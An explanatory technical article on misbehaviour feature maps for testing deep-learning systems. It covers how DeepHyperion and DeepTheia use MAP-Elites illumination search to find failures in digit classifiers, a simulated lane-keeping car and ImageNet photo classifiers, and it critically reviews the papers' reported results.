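# Feature maps of misbehaviour for deep-learning driving and vision systems

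## What a misbehaviour feature map is

A misbehaviour feature map is a grid of test inputs for a deep-learning system, which is software that relies on a neural network trained on examples. Its axes are properties a person can name, such as how thick a pen stroke is or how sharply a road bends. Each cell covers one range of values on each axis and holds the input on which the system behaved worst, out of those a search found in those ranges. A misbehaviour is any output that breaks the stated requirement, such as a misread digit or steering that takes a car out of its lane. Testers make these maps to find out which kinds of input a network handles badly.

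*Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues, 2021) includes a small map for a program that reads handwritten digits. The horizontal axis is discontinuity, or how far the digit breaks up into separate strokes, and the vertical axis is boldness. Each axis has four intervals, so the map has sixteen cells. A cell shows an image of a digit, with a circle marking it if the program misread it. The failures lie along the bottom row, where the strokes are thinnest, and among bold digits with moderate discontinuity.

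The same program scored 99.8% on the 10,000 standard test images, so it misread about twenty. That score measures how often the program errs on images like those in the test set, but it doesn't show what the misread images have in common. If very thin digits are rare in the test set, the program could misread most of them and lose almost no accuracy. With the map, a developer can start to address such errors, for instance by collecting more thin digits for training.

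The map doesn't replace the accuracy figure, because it doesn't show failure rates. A circle means that the search found at least one failure with those properties. An image without a circle is the input closest to failing that the search found in that cell, which doesn't prove that the cell is safe.

The properties on the axes are called features. Structural features, such as boldness, describe the input itself, while behavioural features describe what the system does with the input, such as how much a car's steering angle varies along a road.

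### The two systems under test

The first studies of these maps, in 2021, tested two small research systems. One is a digit classifier that takes a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels in the format of MNIST, a public database of 70,000 handwritten digits. For *DeepHyperion*, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) trained a ready-made convolutional network (one that slides small filters across an image) from the Keras software library, using the default settings. Its last layer outputs a confidence value for each of the ten digits, and the digit with the highest value is the classifier's answer. The classifier misbehaves when that digit is wrong.

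That rule also gives a measure of how close a correct answer came to being wrong, which is the confidence in the right digit minus the highest confidence in any other. If an image of a 5 gets 0.70 for "5" and 0.20 for the next most likely digit, the result is 0.50. If it gets 0.40 for "5" and 0.55 for "6", the result is −0.15 and the image is a failure. Testers call this number the fitness of the input, and a lower fitness means worse behaviour.

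The other system is a simulated car that has to stay in the right-hand lane. Its network follows a design called DAVE-2. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, developed it at the chip company NVIDIA to turn the pixels of one front-facing camera directly into a steering command, with no separate step for finding lane markings. NVIDIA's network had about 250,000 parameters in nine layers: one that normalises the image, five convolutional and three fully connected. (The DeepHyperion paper describes three convolutional layers and five fully connected ones, which is probably a slip.)

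Zohdinasab and colleagues trained their own copy of the network in BeamNG.research, a free research edition of a commercial driving game. The simulator's autopilot, which has access to the exact road geometry, drove 30 randomly generated roads at up to 15 miles an hour. The network learned to reproduce the autopilot's steering from the camera images.

A test input for this system is a whole road. The roads are flat, with two lanes and grass on both sides, and the weather is always clear. The car drives the road in the simulator and misbehaves if its centre of mass leaves the lane. Fitness is the smallest value of *w*/2 − *d* during the drive, where *w* is the width of the lane and *d* is the car's distance from the lane's centre. In a lane four metres wide, a car that strays at most 1.5 metres from the centre has a fitness of 0.5, and one that strays up to 2.3 metres has a fitness of −0.3.

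It matters to judge the drive as a whole because steering errors interact. The car can recover from one bad command a moment later, or drift out of its lane through a run of small errors. In the second 2021 study, the network's mean squared steering error on test images was only 4.31 × 10⁻⁵, but the study's feature map of roads shows the car leaving its lane on roads with sharp curves, regardless of the number of turns.

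Like accuracy, NVIDIA's measure of driving performance does not show whether failures cluster in particular conditions. Bojarski and colleagues counted each human intervention as six seconds of non-autonomous driving and reported the remaining percentage of the time as "autonomy". Ten interventions in 600 seconds give 90% autonomy, whether all ten happened at sharp bends or at ten unrelated places.

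### Three ways of looking for failures

Random testing draws inputs from a generator and ignores earlier results. One advantage is that the share of failing tests estimates how often the system fails on the generator's inputs. But rare combinations of features get few tests, and a generator that chooses evenly among its options can still fill a feature map very unevenly.

Suppose a generator builds roads with eight bends and draws the sharpness of each bend independently and uniformly from a fixed range. The chance that all eight fall in the gentlest third is (1/3)⁸, or one in 6,561. The chance that at least one falls in the sharpest third is 1 − (2/3)⁸, or 96%. On a map with three equal rows for the sharpest bend, nearly every random road would therefore land in the same row. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes the same effect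 for objects placed at random in a scene. The average distance between them clusters tightly around its expected value, so scenes with very spread-out or very crowded objects almost never occur.

Worst-case search builds on earlier results by keeping the inputs that brought the system closest to failing, varying them and repeating. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes falsification, which looks for any disturbance that makes the system break a safety property, from search for the most likely failure under some model of the world. Worst-case search is a sensible use of a testing budget when the only question is whether a system can fail.

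Searching for the most extreme scenario is less useful for finding out where the system stops being reliable. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) object that such a scenario is often easy to find and unlikely to happen. Their example is a person who steadily pushes the joystick of an assistive robot arm in the wrong direction. They would rather know how noisy the person's input can get before the robot fails.

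Illumination search looks for the worst-behaving example in every cell of the map. The invented grid below compares it with worst-case search on the lane-keeping car. In each cell, the first number is how many failing roads the worst-case search returned, and the second is the fitness, in metres, of the one road that the illumination search kept.

| Sharpest bend | Few turns | Several turns | Many turns |
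|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0 / +1.2 | 0 / +0.6 | 0 / −0.1 |
| Medium | 0 / +0.9 | 0 / +0.4 | 0 / +0.1 |
| Sharp | 0 / −0.2 | 2 / −0.4 | 18 / −0.9 |

The worst-case search returned twenty failures, eighteen of them versions of one road with many turns and a sharp bend. Once it had found a road where the car ran 0.9 metres out of its lane, small changes to that road gave the best scores, so the search stayed close to it. The illumination search returned nine roads, four of them failures. One of these failures is on a road of many gentle turns, where the car only just leaves the lane. A worst-case search would discard that road as a poor result, but an engineer would probably want to see it because nothing about the road looks dangerous.

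Worst-case search returns twenty failures and illumination returns four. However, worst-case search finds only two mapped misbehaviours (cells that contain at least one failure), while illumination finds four. Illumination keeps only one example per cell, so if roads in the same cell fail for two different reasons, the map shows only one of them.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran this comparison on a simulated robot arm that helps a joystick user reach for a bottle. One of their maps had the distance between two bottles on one axis and the user's deviation from a straight path on the other. After 10,000 simulated scenarios per run, illumination search had filled 63.0% of the cells on average, random testing 48.4% and a standard worst-case optimiser 38.9%. The optimiser covered less of the map than random testing even though the researchers had set it up to restart and take large steps.

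The researchers were surprised that their map also showed failures where the simulated user steered almost perfectly. When they replayed those scenarios, they saw that one bottle stood close behind the other and that the robot stopped at the nearer one. The map had no axis for the bottles' alignment, so they needed the stored example as well as the cell's position to find the cause.

### From walking robots to DeepHyperion

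Most of this work is based on an illumination algorithm called MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites). Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, explain it with robot design. MAP-Elites looks for the fastest robot at each combination of height and weight, rather than only the fastest overall, so that an engineer can see how height and weight affect speed. It repeatedly picks a robot already on the map, changes it a little at random and measures the result. The new robot goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

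A small change can move a design into a different cell, so a good design in one part of the map becomes the starting point for others. Mouret and Clune note that a cell may still stay empty, either because physics rules out a robot of that height and weight or because the search missed one that exists. Similarly, a cell in a misbehaviour map may be empty because no input can have that combination of features or because the search didn't find one.

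The algorithm came from evolutionary robotics, a field that evolves robot bodies and controllers through mutation and selection. Cully, Clune and colleagues used it to prepare a six-legged robot for damage in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014). Their map had six axes, one for the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Each axis had five values, giving 15,625 cells, and the search found walking gaits for about 13,000 of them. When the researchers damaged or removed legs, the robot tried promising gaits from the map and typically took about a minute to find one that worked.

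Software testers reverse the performance measure, so the search keeps the input on which the system does worst and the map shows misbehaviour instead of good solutions. Zohdinasab and colleagues did this in 2021 with a tool called DeepHyperion, which they present as the first use of illumination search to test deep-learning systems.

That claim needs qualifying, because Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) had already used MAP-Elites on image classifiers seven years earlier, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They evolved images that looked like static or abstract patterns to a person, but that a network trained on MNIST labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Their archive had one slot for each label the network could give, so it recorded which labels an image could trigger. It had no axis for any property of the image, and no one could say what the correct labels were because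 the images weren't recognisable digits.

DeepHyperion differs on both counts. Its axes are features of the input or of the system's behaviour. It makes new tests by changing a compact description of the input, called an input model, such as the curves that trace a digit or the control points of a road. This makes the results more likely to remain digits and roads. Its novelty in 2021 was therefore more the map of interpretable features than the use of the algorithm on a neural network.

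DeepHyperion grew out of a complaint about the reports that earlier testing tools gave developers. Testers of ordinary software check how many lines of code their tests run, but a neural network runs much the same lines for every input, so researchers proposed neuron coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the usual definition, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. *DeepXplore* (2017), an early neuron-coverage tool, reports that all 10,000 MNIST test images together reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% coverage on three digit classifiers.

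Zohdinasab and colleagues accept that tools guided by such measures find plenty of failures, but they object that a developer can't identify a cause from the coverage report. Someone who reads that 42% of the neurons stayed inactive can't tell whether the missing tests are thin digits, tilted ones or something else.

### The other meaning of "feature map"

Most writing about neural networks uses "feature map" differently, to mean an array of numbers inside a convolutional network. The array records how strongly a filter in one of the network's layers responds at each position in an image. Bojarski and colleagues use the term this way when they look inside DAVE-2. For a picture of an unpaved road, the network's first feature maps clearly show the road's outline, and for a picture of a forest they contain mostly noise.

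Both meanings of "feature map" appear in the testing literature. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Bu and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that looks for vulnerable feature maps, meaning internal arrays that lead the network to a wrong answer when disturbed. The tool doesn't produce a grid like DeepHyperion's. An internal feature map describes the network's response to a single image, and its axes are positions in that image, whereas a misbehaviour feature map collects the results of many separate tests along axes that a person chose. Robotics papers use other names for this second kind of map, including "archive" and "behaviour-performance map", and Nikolaidis classes the methods that build them as "quality diversity".

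## Choosing the features that form the axes

A feature map can only show patterns in the features used as its axes. The robot-arm map, for instance, had no axis for how the two bottles lined up, so it couldn't show why the robot failed. So a useful feature has to be related to the system's failures. A program also has to be able to measure it, since the search places thousands of inputs on the map without anyone looking at them.

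Testers have found such features in two ways. For DeepHyperion, people looked at a sample of inputs, agreed on how the inputs differed, and then searched for formulas that matched their judgement. DeepTheia, a later tool from three of the DeepHyperion researchers, takes its axes from inside a trained neural network.

### Labelling by hand

The DeepHyperion procedure starts with open coding, a qualitative research method in which people create categories as they go through the raw material. Zohdinasab and colleagues did the labelling themselves. Three of them labelled the digits, and all four labelled the roads.

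Feature selection began with a pilot in which a web application gave each of the three assessors 20 of 30 images drawn at random from MNIST, so two people saw every image. The assessors typed in labels that paired a feature's name with a value on a five-point scale, such as boldness +2 for a very thick stroke. They could reuse a label from the application's list of existing ones or invent another. The procedure also lets assessors see what the system did with an input, such as the digit it predicted or the path the car drove, so they can propose behavioural features as well as structural ones.

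After the pilot, the assessors held a consensus meeting. They ignored differences of one point, such as "low" against "very low", but had to resolve larger ones. They also agreed on what each feature name meant, for example that a digit's smoothness depends mostly on whether it has sharp angles. Assessors can use the meeting to add features they all missed while labelling. They identified boldness, smoothness and discontinuity during the digit pilot, and added rotation (how far the digit tilts left or right) at the meeting.

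Once the three assessors agreed on what the features meant, one rating per input was enough, so they labelled another 600 digits, 200 each. For the driving system, the four assessors first rated 40 randomly generated roads, with two people per road, and then 400 more, 100 each. They named three features: smoothness (whether the turns are gentle or sharp), complexity (whether the road is nearly straight or full of turns) and orientation (how many compass directions it covers).

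The labelling did not take long. According to Zohdinasab and colleagues, each image took up to a minute, so the 660 ratings for the digits took at most 11 hours and the 480 for the roads at most 8, divided among three or four people.

### From a name to a formula

The second half of the procedure is metric identification. The researchers wrote several candidate formulas for each feature and computed them on all 630 digits and 440 roads. They compared the results with the human ratings using Pearson's correlation coefficient, which is 1 or −1 when two sets of values lie exactly on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For each feature, they kept the formula with the strongest correlation, provided it was statistically significant (*p* < 0.05).

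| System | Feature | Best metric | Agreement in the pilot | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discontinuity | Moves | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digits | Boldness | Luminosity | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digits | Rotation | Orientation | not measured | 0.43 |
| Digits | Smoothness | Average angle | 66% | 0.05 |
| Roads | Orientation | Direction coverage | 89.5% | 0.66 |
| Roads | Complexity | Turn count | 87.5% | 0.63 |
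| Roads | Smoothness | Maximum curvature | 95.8% | −0.60 |

Agreement here is the share of inputs on which two ratings differed by at most one point. This measure is lenient, because two people picking values at random from a five-point scale would agree 52% of the time (13 of 25 possible pairs).

By that standard, 66% for the smoothness of digits is poor. The best formula for it, the average angle of the curves that trace the digit, had a correlation of only 0.05 with the ratings (*p* = 0.241). The researchers dropped the feature because people found it hard to judge and no formula matched their judgements. The first problem probably contributed to the second, since no formula can closely match ratings that are partly noise. The average angle may measure a real property of a digit, but nobody could confirm that this property is what people mean by "smooth".

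The threshold for keeping a metric was low, because with 630 images any correlation with human ratings above about 0.08 is statistically significant. Rotation passed with 0.43, so a straight-line fit on the metric explains 18% (0.43²) of the variation in the ratings, compared with 81% for discontinuity. A digit at the "strongly tilted" end of a map may therefore not look strongly tilted to a person, but positions on the discontinuity axis should usually match what people see.

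### What the metrics measure

Luminosity is the number of pixels brighter than 127 on a scale from 0 to 255. MNIST digits are light on a black background, so this is the area of the ink. That area depends on the stroke's length as well as its thickness, so an 8 has more ink than a 1 drawn with the same pen. This may be one reason the correlation between luminosity and boldness is only 0.67. Stroke length should matter less in the published maps, because those searches started only from images of the digit 5.

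To compute the moves metric, a program converts the image into curves and adds up the straight-line distances between consecutive sections of the digit. A digit in one piece scores zero, and a digit with one wide gap can score higher than a digit with two narrow ones. The orientation metric is the slope of a straight line fitted through all the non-black pixels.

The road metrics use points along the centre line. Turn count is the number of times the road changes direction by more than 5° from one segment to the next. Direction coverage is the number of compass sectors, out of 36 sectors of 10°, in which at least one segment points. A straight road covers one sector, and a steady right-angle bend covers nine or ten.

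The original DeepHyperion paper measured a road's smoothness by its minimum turn radius, the smallest radius among the circles through each set of three consecutive points on the road. This metric had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings. The researchers later replaced it with maximum curvature, which is one divided by that radius. The new correlation was −0.60, negative because a smoother road has a lower curvature.

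The match with people's ratings barely improved, but the roads spread out differently along the axis. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain that the radius varied widely on smooth roads, where driving systems seldom have difficulty. Suppose a radius axis runs from 0 to 500 metres in 25 cells. Bends of 10 and 15 metres share a cell, while bends of 150 and 450 metres are fifteen cells apart. On a curvature axis from 0 to 0.125 per metre, also with 25 cells, the two sharp bends are seven cells apart and the two gentle ones are in neighbouring cells. The curvature axis therefore gives more cells to the roads where the car is likely to fail.

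### Properties of the road or of the drive

The metrics so far are all structural. For the driving system, the researchers added two behavioural metrics from an existing study of driving quality. Steering-angle variation is the standard deviation of the steering angles along the road. If the steering angle stays at 10° through a long bend, the variation is zero, but if it keeps switching between 10° left and 10° right, the variation is 10°. The researchers use this metric to measure passenger comfort.

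Zohdinasab and colleagues measure safety by mean lateral position, the average distance between the centre of the car and the centre of its lane. By this definition, a higher value means driving nearer the edge of the lane, but they link lower values with driving near the edge when discussing one of their maps. Neither metric went through the labelling procedure, so there are no human ratings to check them against.

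Structural features have several practical advantages. A program can count a road's turns before any test, whereas measuring steering variation requires a simulated drive of several minutes. A road also stays in the same cell of a structural map whichever network drives it, so a developer can compare two versions of a system cell by cell. On a behavioural map, the same road may move to another cell after retraining. A developer who learns that sharp turns cause failures can collect roads with sharp turns, but can't pick out roads that cause erratic steering until the system has driven them.

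Behavioural features can reveal problems that the shape of the road doesn't explain. The DeepHyperion experiments used five pairs of axes for the car, of which one was purely structural, one purely behavioural and three mixed. The structural pair, turn count and minimum radius, gave no region where failure was highly likely, but the behavioural pair did. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest that behavioural features may be better at characterising failures, though lateral position has an advantage because it overlaps with the failure criterion. A mixed map avoids some of the trade-off between identifying failures and describing the road. For example, the map of mean lateral position against minimum radius also had a clear region of likely failure.

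The researchers used two axes at a time so that people could read the maps. The algorithm accepts more axes, but the grid grows quickly. With 25 cells per axis, two axes give 625 cells and three give 15,625.

### How finely to divide an axis

A feature's value becomes a position on the grid through a simple rule:

*x* = ⌊*α* · *f*⌋

Here *f* is the feature's value, *α* is a scaling factor and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The tester sets *α* to the desired number of cells divided by the feature's expected range. If the tester expects values from 0 to 2 and wants 100 cells, *α* is 50, and an input with a value of 1.37 goes into cell 68.

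The expected range doesn't have to be exact, because the map grows when an input falls outside it. If the first input lands at position (2, 3), the map has one cell. If the next lands at (5, 1), the map grows to four columns and three rows, so it has 12 cells, two of them filled.

The scaling factor stays fixed during the search. Zohdinasab and colleagues considered letting it adjust, which would suit a feature whose range nobody knows in advance. But each adjustment would move inputs between cells, so the program would have to find the worst input in every cell again. It would also have to store every input it had generated, including the ones it had rejected.

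After the search, the tester can redraw the map at another resolution with a second rule, where *G* is the number of cells wanted:

*x*′ = ⌊*G* · (*f* − min) / (max − min)⌋

When the researchers compare tools, they take each feature's minimum and maximum from all runs of all the tools, so that every map covers the same ranges. This makes the comparison fair, but the cell boundaries then depend on which runs are in the experiment. One road with an extreme value stretches the axis, so the other roads fall into fewer cells. Counts of filled cells are therefore not comparable between two studies with different ranges, even if both used 25 cells per axis.

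A grid that is too coarse hides the boundary between inputs that fail and inputs that don't. Suppose luminosity, the number of light pixels, runs from 0 to 200, and a classifier fails only on digits with luminosity below 20. With four cells, the lowest covers 0 to 50. Since the search keeps the worst input it finds in each cell, the map marks that whole range as failing, and a developer might conclude that a digit with 45 light pixels is a problem. With 25 cells of eight pixels each, only the lowest three contain failures. The four-by-four map of digits is easy to read but has this weakness.

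If the grid is too fine, cells may receive only one or two inputs each, too few to estimate reliably how often the system fails on inputs of that kind.

The researchers advise using more than 25 cells per axis, though their own experiments use 25. They offer the number as a rule of thumb from experience. The DeepTheia researchers later cited it as an established guideline, and also looked at the maps to confirm that nearby cells held similar images. A tester with a different system would do better to redraw the same results at two or three resolutions and see whether the failing regions stay in place.

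### Taking the axes from a neural network

The DeepHyperion paper acknowledges that the expert procedure gets harder as inputs become more complex. Several people could agree on how much of a pizza is hidden behind a hand in a photograph, but it is harder to write a formula that measures this from the pixels. DeepHyperion also needs an input model to make new tests, and photographs have no equivalent of the few curves that trace a digit.

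Zohdinasab's doctoral thesis, *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems* (2024), introduced DeepTheia to automate both steps. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella published a journal version, *Automated Feature Extraction for Testing Deep Learning Systems through Illumination Search* (2026), with the same main results and some further explanation.

An image classifier turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. The early layers of the network respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the later layers to combinations of shapes, colours and textures. DeepTheia records the output of a late layer as a feature vector, which it uses to describe the image.

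DeepTheia can take the vector from the last layer before the one that produces the confidence values in the system under test, or from a separate network trained on other images. The experiments used VGG16, a popular image classifier from the University of Oxford. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, its last pooling layer, which condenses the output of the filters before it, produces 25,088 numbers (7 × 7 × 512).

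A map with 25,088 axes would be useless, because nearly every image would have a cell to itself. DeepTheia reduces the vectors with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which a set of points varies most. It then finds the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The researchers fitted it to the training images of one class, such as all the 5s, and kept the first two directions. An image's coordinate on axis *i* is

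*l*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · (*v* − *m*)

where *v* is the image's feature vector, *m* is the average vector and *u*ᵢ is the direction. The rounding rule above then turns the coordinate into a cell.

Each axis is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the vector, and its only description is the list of weights. The method also captures variation in general, regardless of whether it relates to failures. If photographs of teddy bears differ mainly in background colour, the first axis may follow background colour, whether or not this affects the classifier.

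### Altering photographs with a diffusion model

For digits, DeepTheia makes new tests as DeepHyperion does, by moving the points that define the curves. For photographs it uses a diffusion model, which is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. To train such a model, developers add random noise to an image and have the network predict what they added. Training minimises the average of

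‖*ε* − *ε*θ(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖²

where *ε* is the noise, *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps of adding noise and *ε*θ is the network's prediction. The trained model can start from a noisy image, subtract the noise it predicts and repeat until the picture is clean. DeepTheia uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, which works on a compressed version of the image and expands it at the end.

DeepTheia mutates a photograph by giving a generative model the original as a reference, along with a text prompt such as "A photo of pizza, best quality, extremely detailed". The reference keeps the new image similar to the original. The prompt is meant to ensure that the image still shows a pizza, because the test counts any other label from the classifier as a misbehaviour. Generative models can still produce images that no longer belong to their class, so failures found this way need checking.

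The guidance scale, which the researchers set to 5, determines how closely the image follows the prompt. They set the number of sampling steps, or rounds of noise removal, to 50. More steps give a better picture but take longer.

Before the search, Zohdinasab and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion for 3,000 training steps on the photographs of the class they were testing, plus 200 images that the model had generated. They say that such tuning typically takes several hours on standard graphics hardware, and they treat it as a step done once for each system. However, they tuned the model on one class at a time, so a tester who followed their method for many classes would have to repeat the tuning for each one.

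### Tests on digits and photographs

The digit experiment used the same type of classifier as DeepHyperion. Each run started from 800 images of the digit 5 and lasted an hour. The photograph experiment tested ResNet50, a pretrained classifier for ImageNet, a public collection of images in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy was 81.17%. The researchers chose two classes, pizza and teddy, and each run started from 100 photographs and lasted three hours. They repeated every experiment ten times and drew all the maps with 25 cells per axis.

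They counted filled cells and also measured how well the cells separated failures from correct answers. If a share *p* of a cell's inputs fail and a share *q* don't, the cell's impurity is 1 − (*p*² + *q*²). It is zero if all the inputs have the same outcome, 0.18 if one in ten fails and 0.5 if half do. The map's impurity is the average over all filled cells, and lower is better. The table gives the results for digits.

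| Axes | Filled cells | Average impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: discontinuity and boldness | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Expert: rotation and boldness | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Expert: rotation and discontinuity | 279.2 | 0.083 |
| Learned from the classifier under test | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| Learned from VGG16 | 346.3 | 0.052 |
| Learned from a deliberately weak classifier | 357.1 | 0.169 |

In the reported figures, learned axes did about as well as the best expert-defined pair of features and better than the other two pairs. This is a more modest result than Zohdinasab and colleagues' conclusion that DeepTheia outperforms expert-defined features. The lowest impurity for learned axes was 0.028, against 0.031 for the best expert pair, rotation and boldness. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant. They also report that VGG16, at 0.052, is not significantly different from the same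 expert pair, although that gap is seven times as wide and the results varied by similar amounts between runs.

Axes taken from the classifier under test also have an advantage. The layer they come from feeds directly into the classifier's answer, so two images with similar values there tend to get the same answer. VGG16 has no such link to the digit classifier, so its result is better evidence that a network's internal representation of an image can replace features chosen by people.

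The weak classifier, which the researchers trained badly on purpose, was 88.12% accurate. Its axes filled the most cells and had by far the worst impurity. Zohdinasab and colleagues explain that a weak network describes images poorly, so images that belong together are scattered over many cells. They rightly conclude that filling many cells doesn't make a map good.

But the weak classifier was evidently also the system under test in that comparison. On the standard test images, its map had 278 filled cells and an impurity of 0.196, which would require failures in at least 109 cells, while the good classifier misclassified fewer than 90 of all 10,000 test images. Some of the extra impurity therefore comes from the weak classifier making more mistakes rather than from worse axes.

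The photograph results have no expert maps to compare with. On pizza, the VGG16 axes filled 185.4 cells with an impurity of 0.011, and the axes from ResNet50, the system under test, filled 146.4 with an impurity of 0.021. On teddy, the VGG16 axes filled 159.2 cells with an impurity of 0.047, and the ResNet50 axes filled 163.9 with an impurity of 0.061. The outside network, VGG16, separated failures better than the system's own layers did, which is encouraging because it had no built-in advantage.

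Both versions of the work sum up the results as an impurity below 0.04 and more than 200 filled cells, but several of their own figures don't fit that summary, including all four cell counts for photographs. About 40% of the filled cells in these maps held a single image, which always gives an impurity of zero. In each case the search covered less of the map than the existing training photographs, which filled between 229 and 276 cells. A search that starts from 100 photographs and runs 50 rounds of noise removal on each new one can't explore very far in three hours.

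### Do images in the same cell look alike?

If an axis has no name, a developer has to work out what a cell means from the images in it. This works only if the images have something visible in common. To test this, the researchers ran two surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, one for digits and one for photographs, and collected 40 completed responses for each.

Each survey had ten questions that compared two groups of four images. One group came from a single cell, and the other came from different cells at least nine steps apart. People chose the more cohesive group, meaning the one whose images were more similar, or answered that the groups were equal. An eleventh question showed the same images on both sides, and the researchers discarded the survey of anyone who did not call them equal.

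People chose the group from a single cell 78.25% of the time for both digits and photographs, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the three answers. They preferred the mixed group in 4% of answers about digits and 8.75% of answers about photographs, and saw no difference in 18.5% and 13%, respectively. The digit figures add up to 100.75%, so at least one of them must be slightly wrong.

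This is good evidence that the cells group similar images, but the comparison was easy. The mixed images came from distant parts of the map, so the survey doesn't show whether people could tell images in one cell from those in a neighbouring cell. Some of the similarity could also come from the search, which makes each new image by slightly varying an earlier one. A cell may therefore hold several variants of the same photograph, which would look alike whatever the axes were.

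The survey also did not ask anyone to say what the images had in common or why the classifier failed on them. In the thesis, Zohdinasab presented the survey as a test of whether people understand the features. The journal version more accurately calls it a test of cohesiveness, and adds that a single learned feature may be hard to interpret on its own.

### Which route to take

Expert axes take a lot of work, mostly to find a formula for each feature and build an input model. The DeepTheia researchers judged this too difficult to do by hand for photographs. Labelling took less than 20 hours of work for the two systems together. With expert axes, the developer gets a result in plain words, such as "the classifier misreads thin digits that lean to the left", and can act on it without special tools.

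The other weakness of expert axes is that they depend on what a few people happen to notice. The assessors missed rotation in the pilot and added it at the meeting, and its metric had the weakest correlation with human ratings of any they kept. Yet of the three expert maps, the one that used rotation and boldness best separated failures from correct answers. A strong correlation with human ratings shows that a metric measures the feature it is named after, but not that the feature is related to failures.

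Learned axes work even when no one has noticed the right property or has a formula for it. Their cells can be useful even without names. If the system keeps failing on teddy photographs in one cell, a developer can run a large collection of unlabelled photographs through the same network, keep those that land in that cell, and add them to the training data after checking their labels. An outside network such as VGG16 is more practical for this because its axes stay the same when the developer retrains the system, while axes taken from the system's own layers change.

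A developer who has to explain the failure, or write a requirement that rules it out, still needs a name for the property that the failing images share. The developer could start with a learned map, look at the images in a failing cell and guess what that property is. Then, as in the second half of the expert procedure, people could rate a sample of images for the property and someone could look for a formula that matches their ratings.

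## Running the search that fills the map

Once a tester has chosen the axes, a program has to find inputs for the cells. DeepHyperion does this by making small changes to inputs that are already on the map. The procedure of Zohdinasab and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Collect a pool of valid inputs, called seeds, and run the system on each of them.
2. Choose a varied subset of the seeds as the starting population and put each one in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one on which the system behaved worst.
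3. Pick a filled cell at random.
4. Copy the input in that cell and change the copy slightly. The result is a mutant.
5. Run the system on the mutant and measure its features and fitness.
6. Put the mutant in its cell if the cell is empty, or if the system behaved worse on the mutant than on the input already there. Otherwise discard it.
7. Go back to step 3 until the time runs out.

In step 3, every filled cell is equally likely to be chosen, whether the system failed on its input or handled it easily. If the search always mutated the input on which the system performed worst, that input's descendants would soon occupy most of the filled cells.

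In step 6, a mutant competes only with the input in its own cell, which may not be its parent's cell. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which a shared search like this found better solutions for each cell than separate searches that each targeted one cell.

The original MAP-Elites can also combine two parents into one offspring, but DeepHyperion uses only mutation. Zohdinasab and colleagues kept this loop for DeepTheia in 2026, with new ways of measuring features and altering photographs.

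### Changing a digit or a road

Randomly changing the pixels of a digit mostly adds specks without changing the handwriting. Pixel-based attacks on a classifier search for the smallest change that causes an error, so the new image tends to stay in the same map cell as the original. DeepHyperion instead changes a model of the input and rebuilds the input from it.

For digits, a program called Potrace turns the image into pure black and white, removes specks and draws a smooth outline around the ink. The outline is a chain of Bézier curves. Each curve has a start point *P*₀, an end point *P*₃ and two control points, *P*₁ and *P*₂, that pull the line towards them:

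*B*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)³*P*₀ + 3(1 − *t*)²*t* *P*₁ + 3(1 − *t*)*t*²*P*₂ + *t*³*P*₃

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, *B*(*t*) moves from the start point to the end point. A mutation shifts these points slightly, and a graphics library turns the new outline back into a greyscale image. Because the curves follow the edge of the ink rather than the path of the pen, a shift can thicken or thin a stroke as well as bend it, which lets the search move along the boldness axis.

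A road starts as ten control points. The first is always in the same place. Each of the others lies 25 metres from the one before, in a direction that differs from the previous segment's by a random angle within a set range. The centre line of the road is a Catmull-Rom spline, a smooth curve that passes through its control points. Moving one point changes the road only near that point.

The size of each shift is a uniform random value between 0.01 and 0.6 for digits and between 1 and 6 for roads. The papers give no units, but the values fit pixels for digits and metres for roads. If a mutation moves the middle of three control points in a straight line 6 metres sideways, the segment leading to it runs at 13.5° to the old direction, and the road has to turn back by 27° at the moved point. With a shift of one metre, the turn at that point is less than 5°.

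The program rejects a mutated road that crosses itself, leaves a square of fixed size, or starts and ends at the same point. It also rejects any mutant identical to its parent. After a rejection, it mutates the same parent again until a mutant passes every check.

For digits, the first DeepHyperion paper required only that the control points stay inside the image grid. In their follow-up study of DeepHyperion-CS, a refined version, Zohdinasab and colleagues describe a stricter check, which requires the Euclidean distance between a mutant and the seed it descends from to be above 0 and below 2. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two images' pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't specify, a distance of 2 is equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white.

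The distance limit is important because every mutant inherits the expected answer of its seed. If a seed shows a 5, the program treats "5" as the correct answer for all its descendants. Without a limit, small changes could add up over hundreds of rounds until the image no longer showed a 5, and the program would still count any other answer as a misbehaviour. But the limit also keeps every mutant near its seed, so the search can't reach a kind of 5 that resembles none of the seeds.

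### Choosing the starting population

DeepHyperion picks its starting population by Manhattan distance on the map, which is the number of steps between two cells when moving only along rows and columns. Cells (2, 3) and (5, 1) are three columns and two rows apart, so their distance is 5. The program picks one seed at random, then keeps adding the seeds farthest from those it has already chosen.

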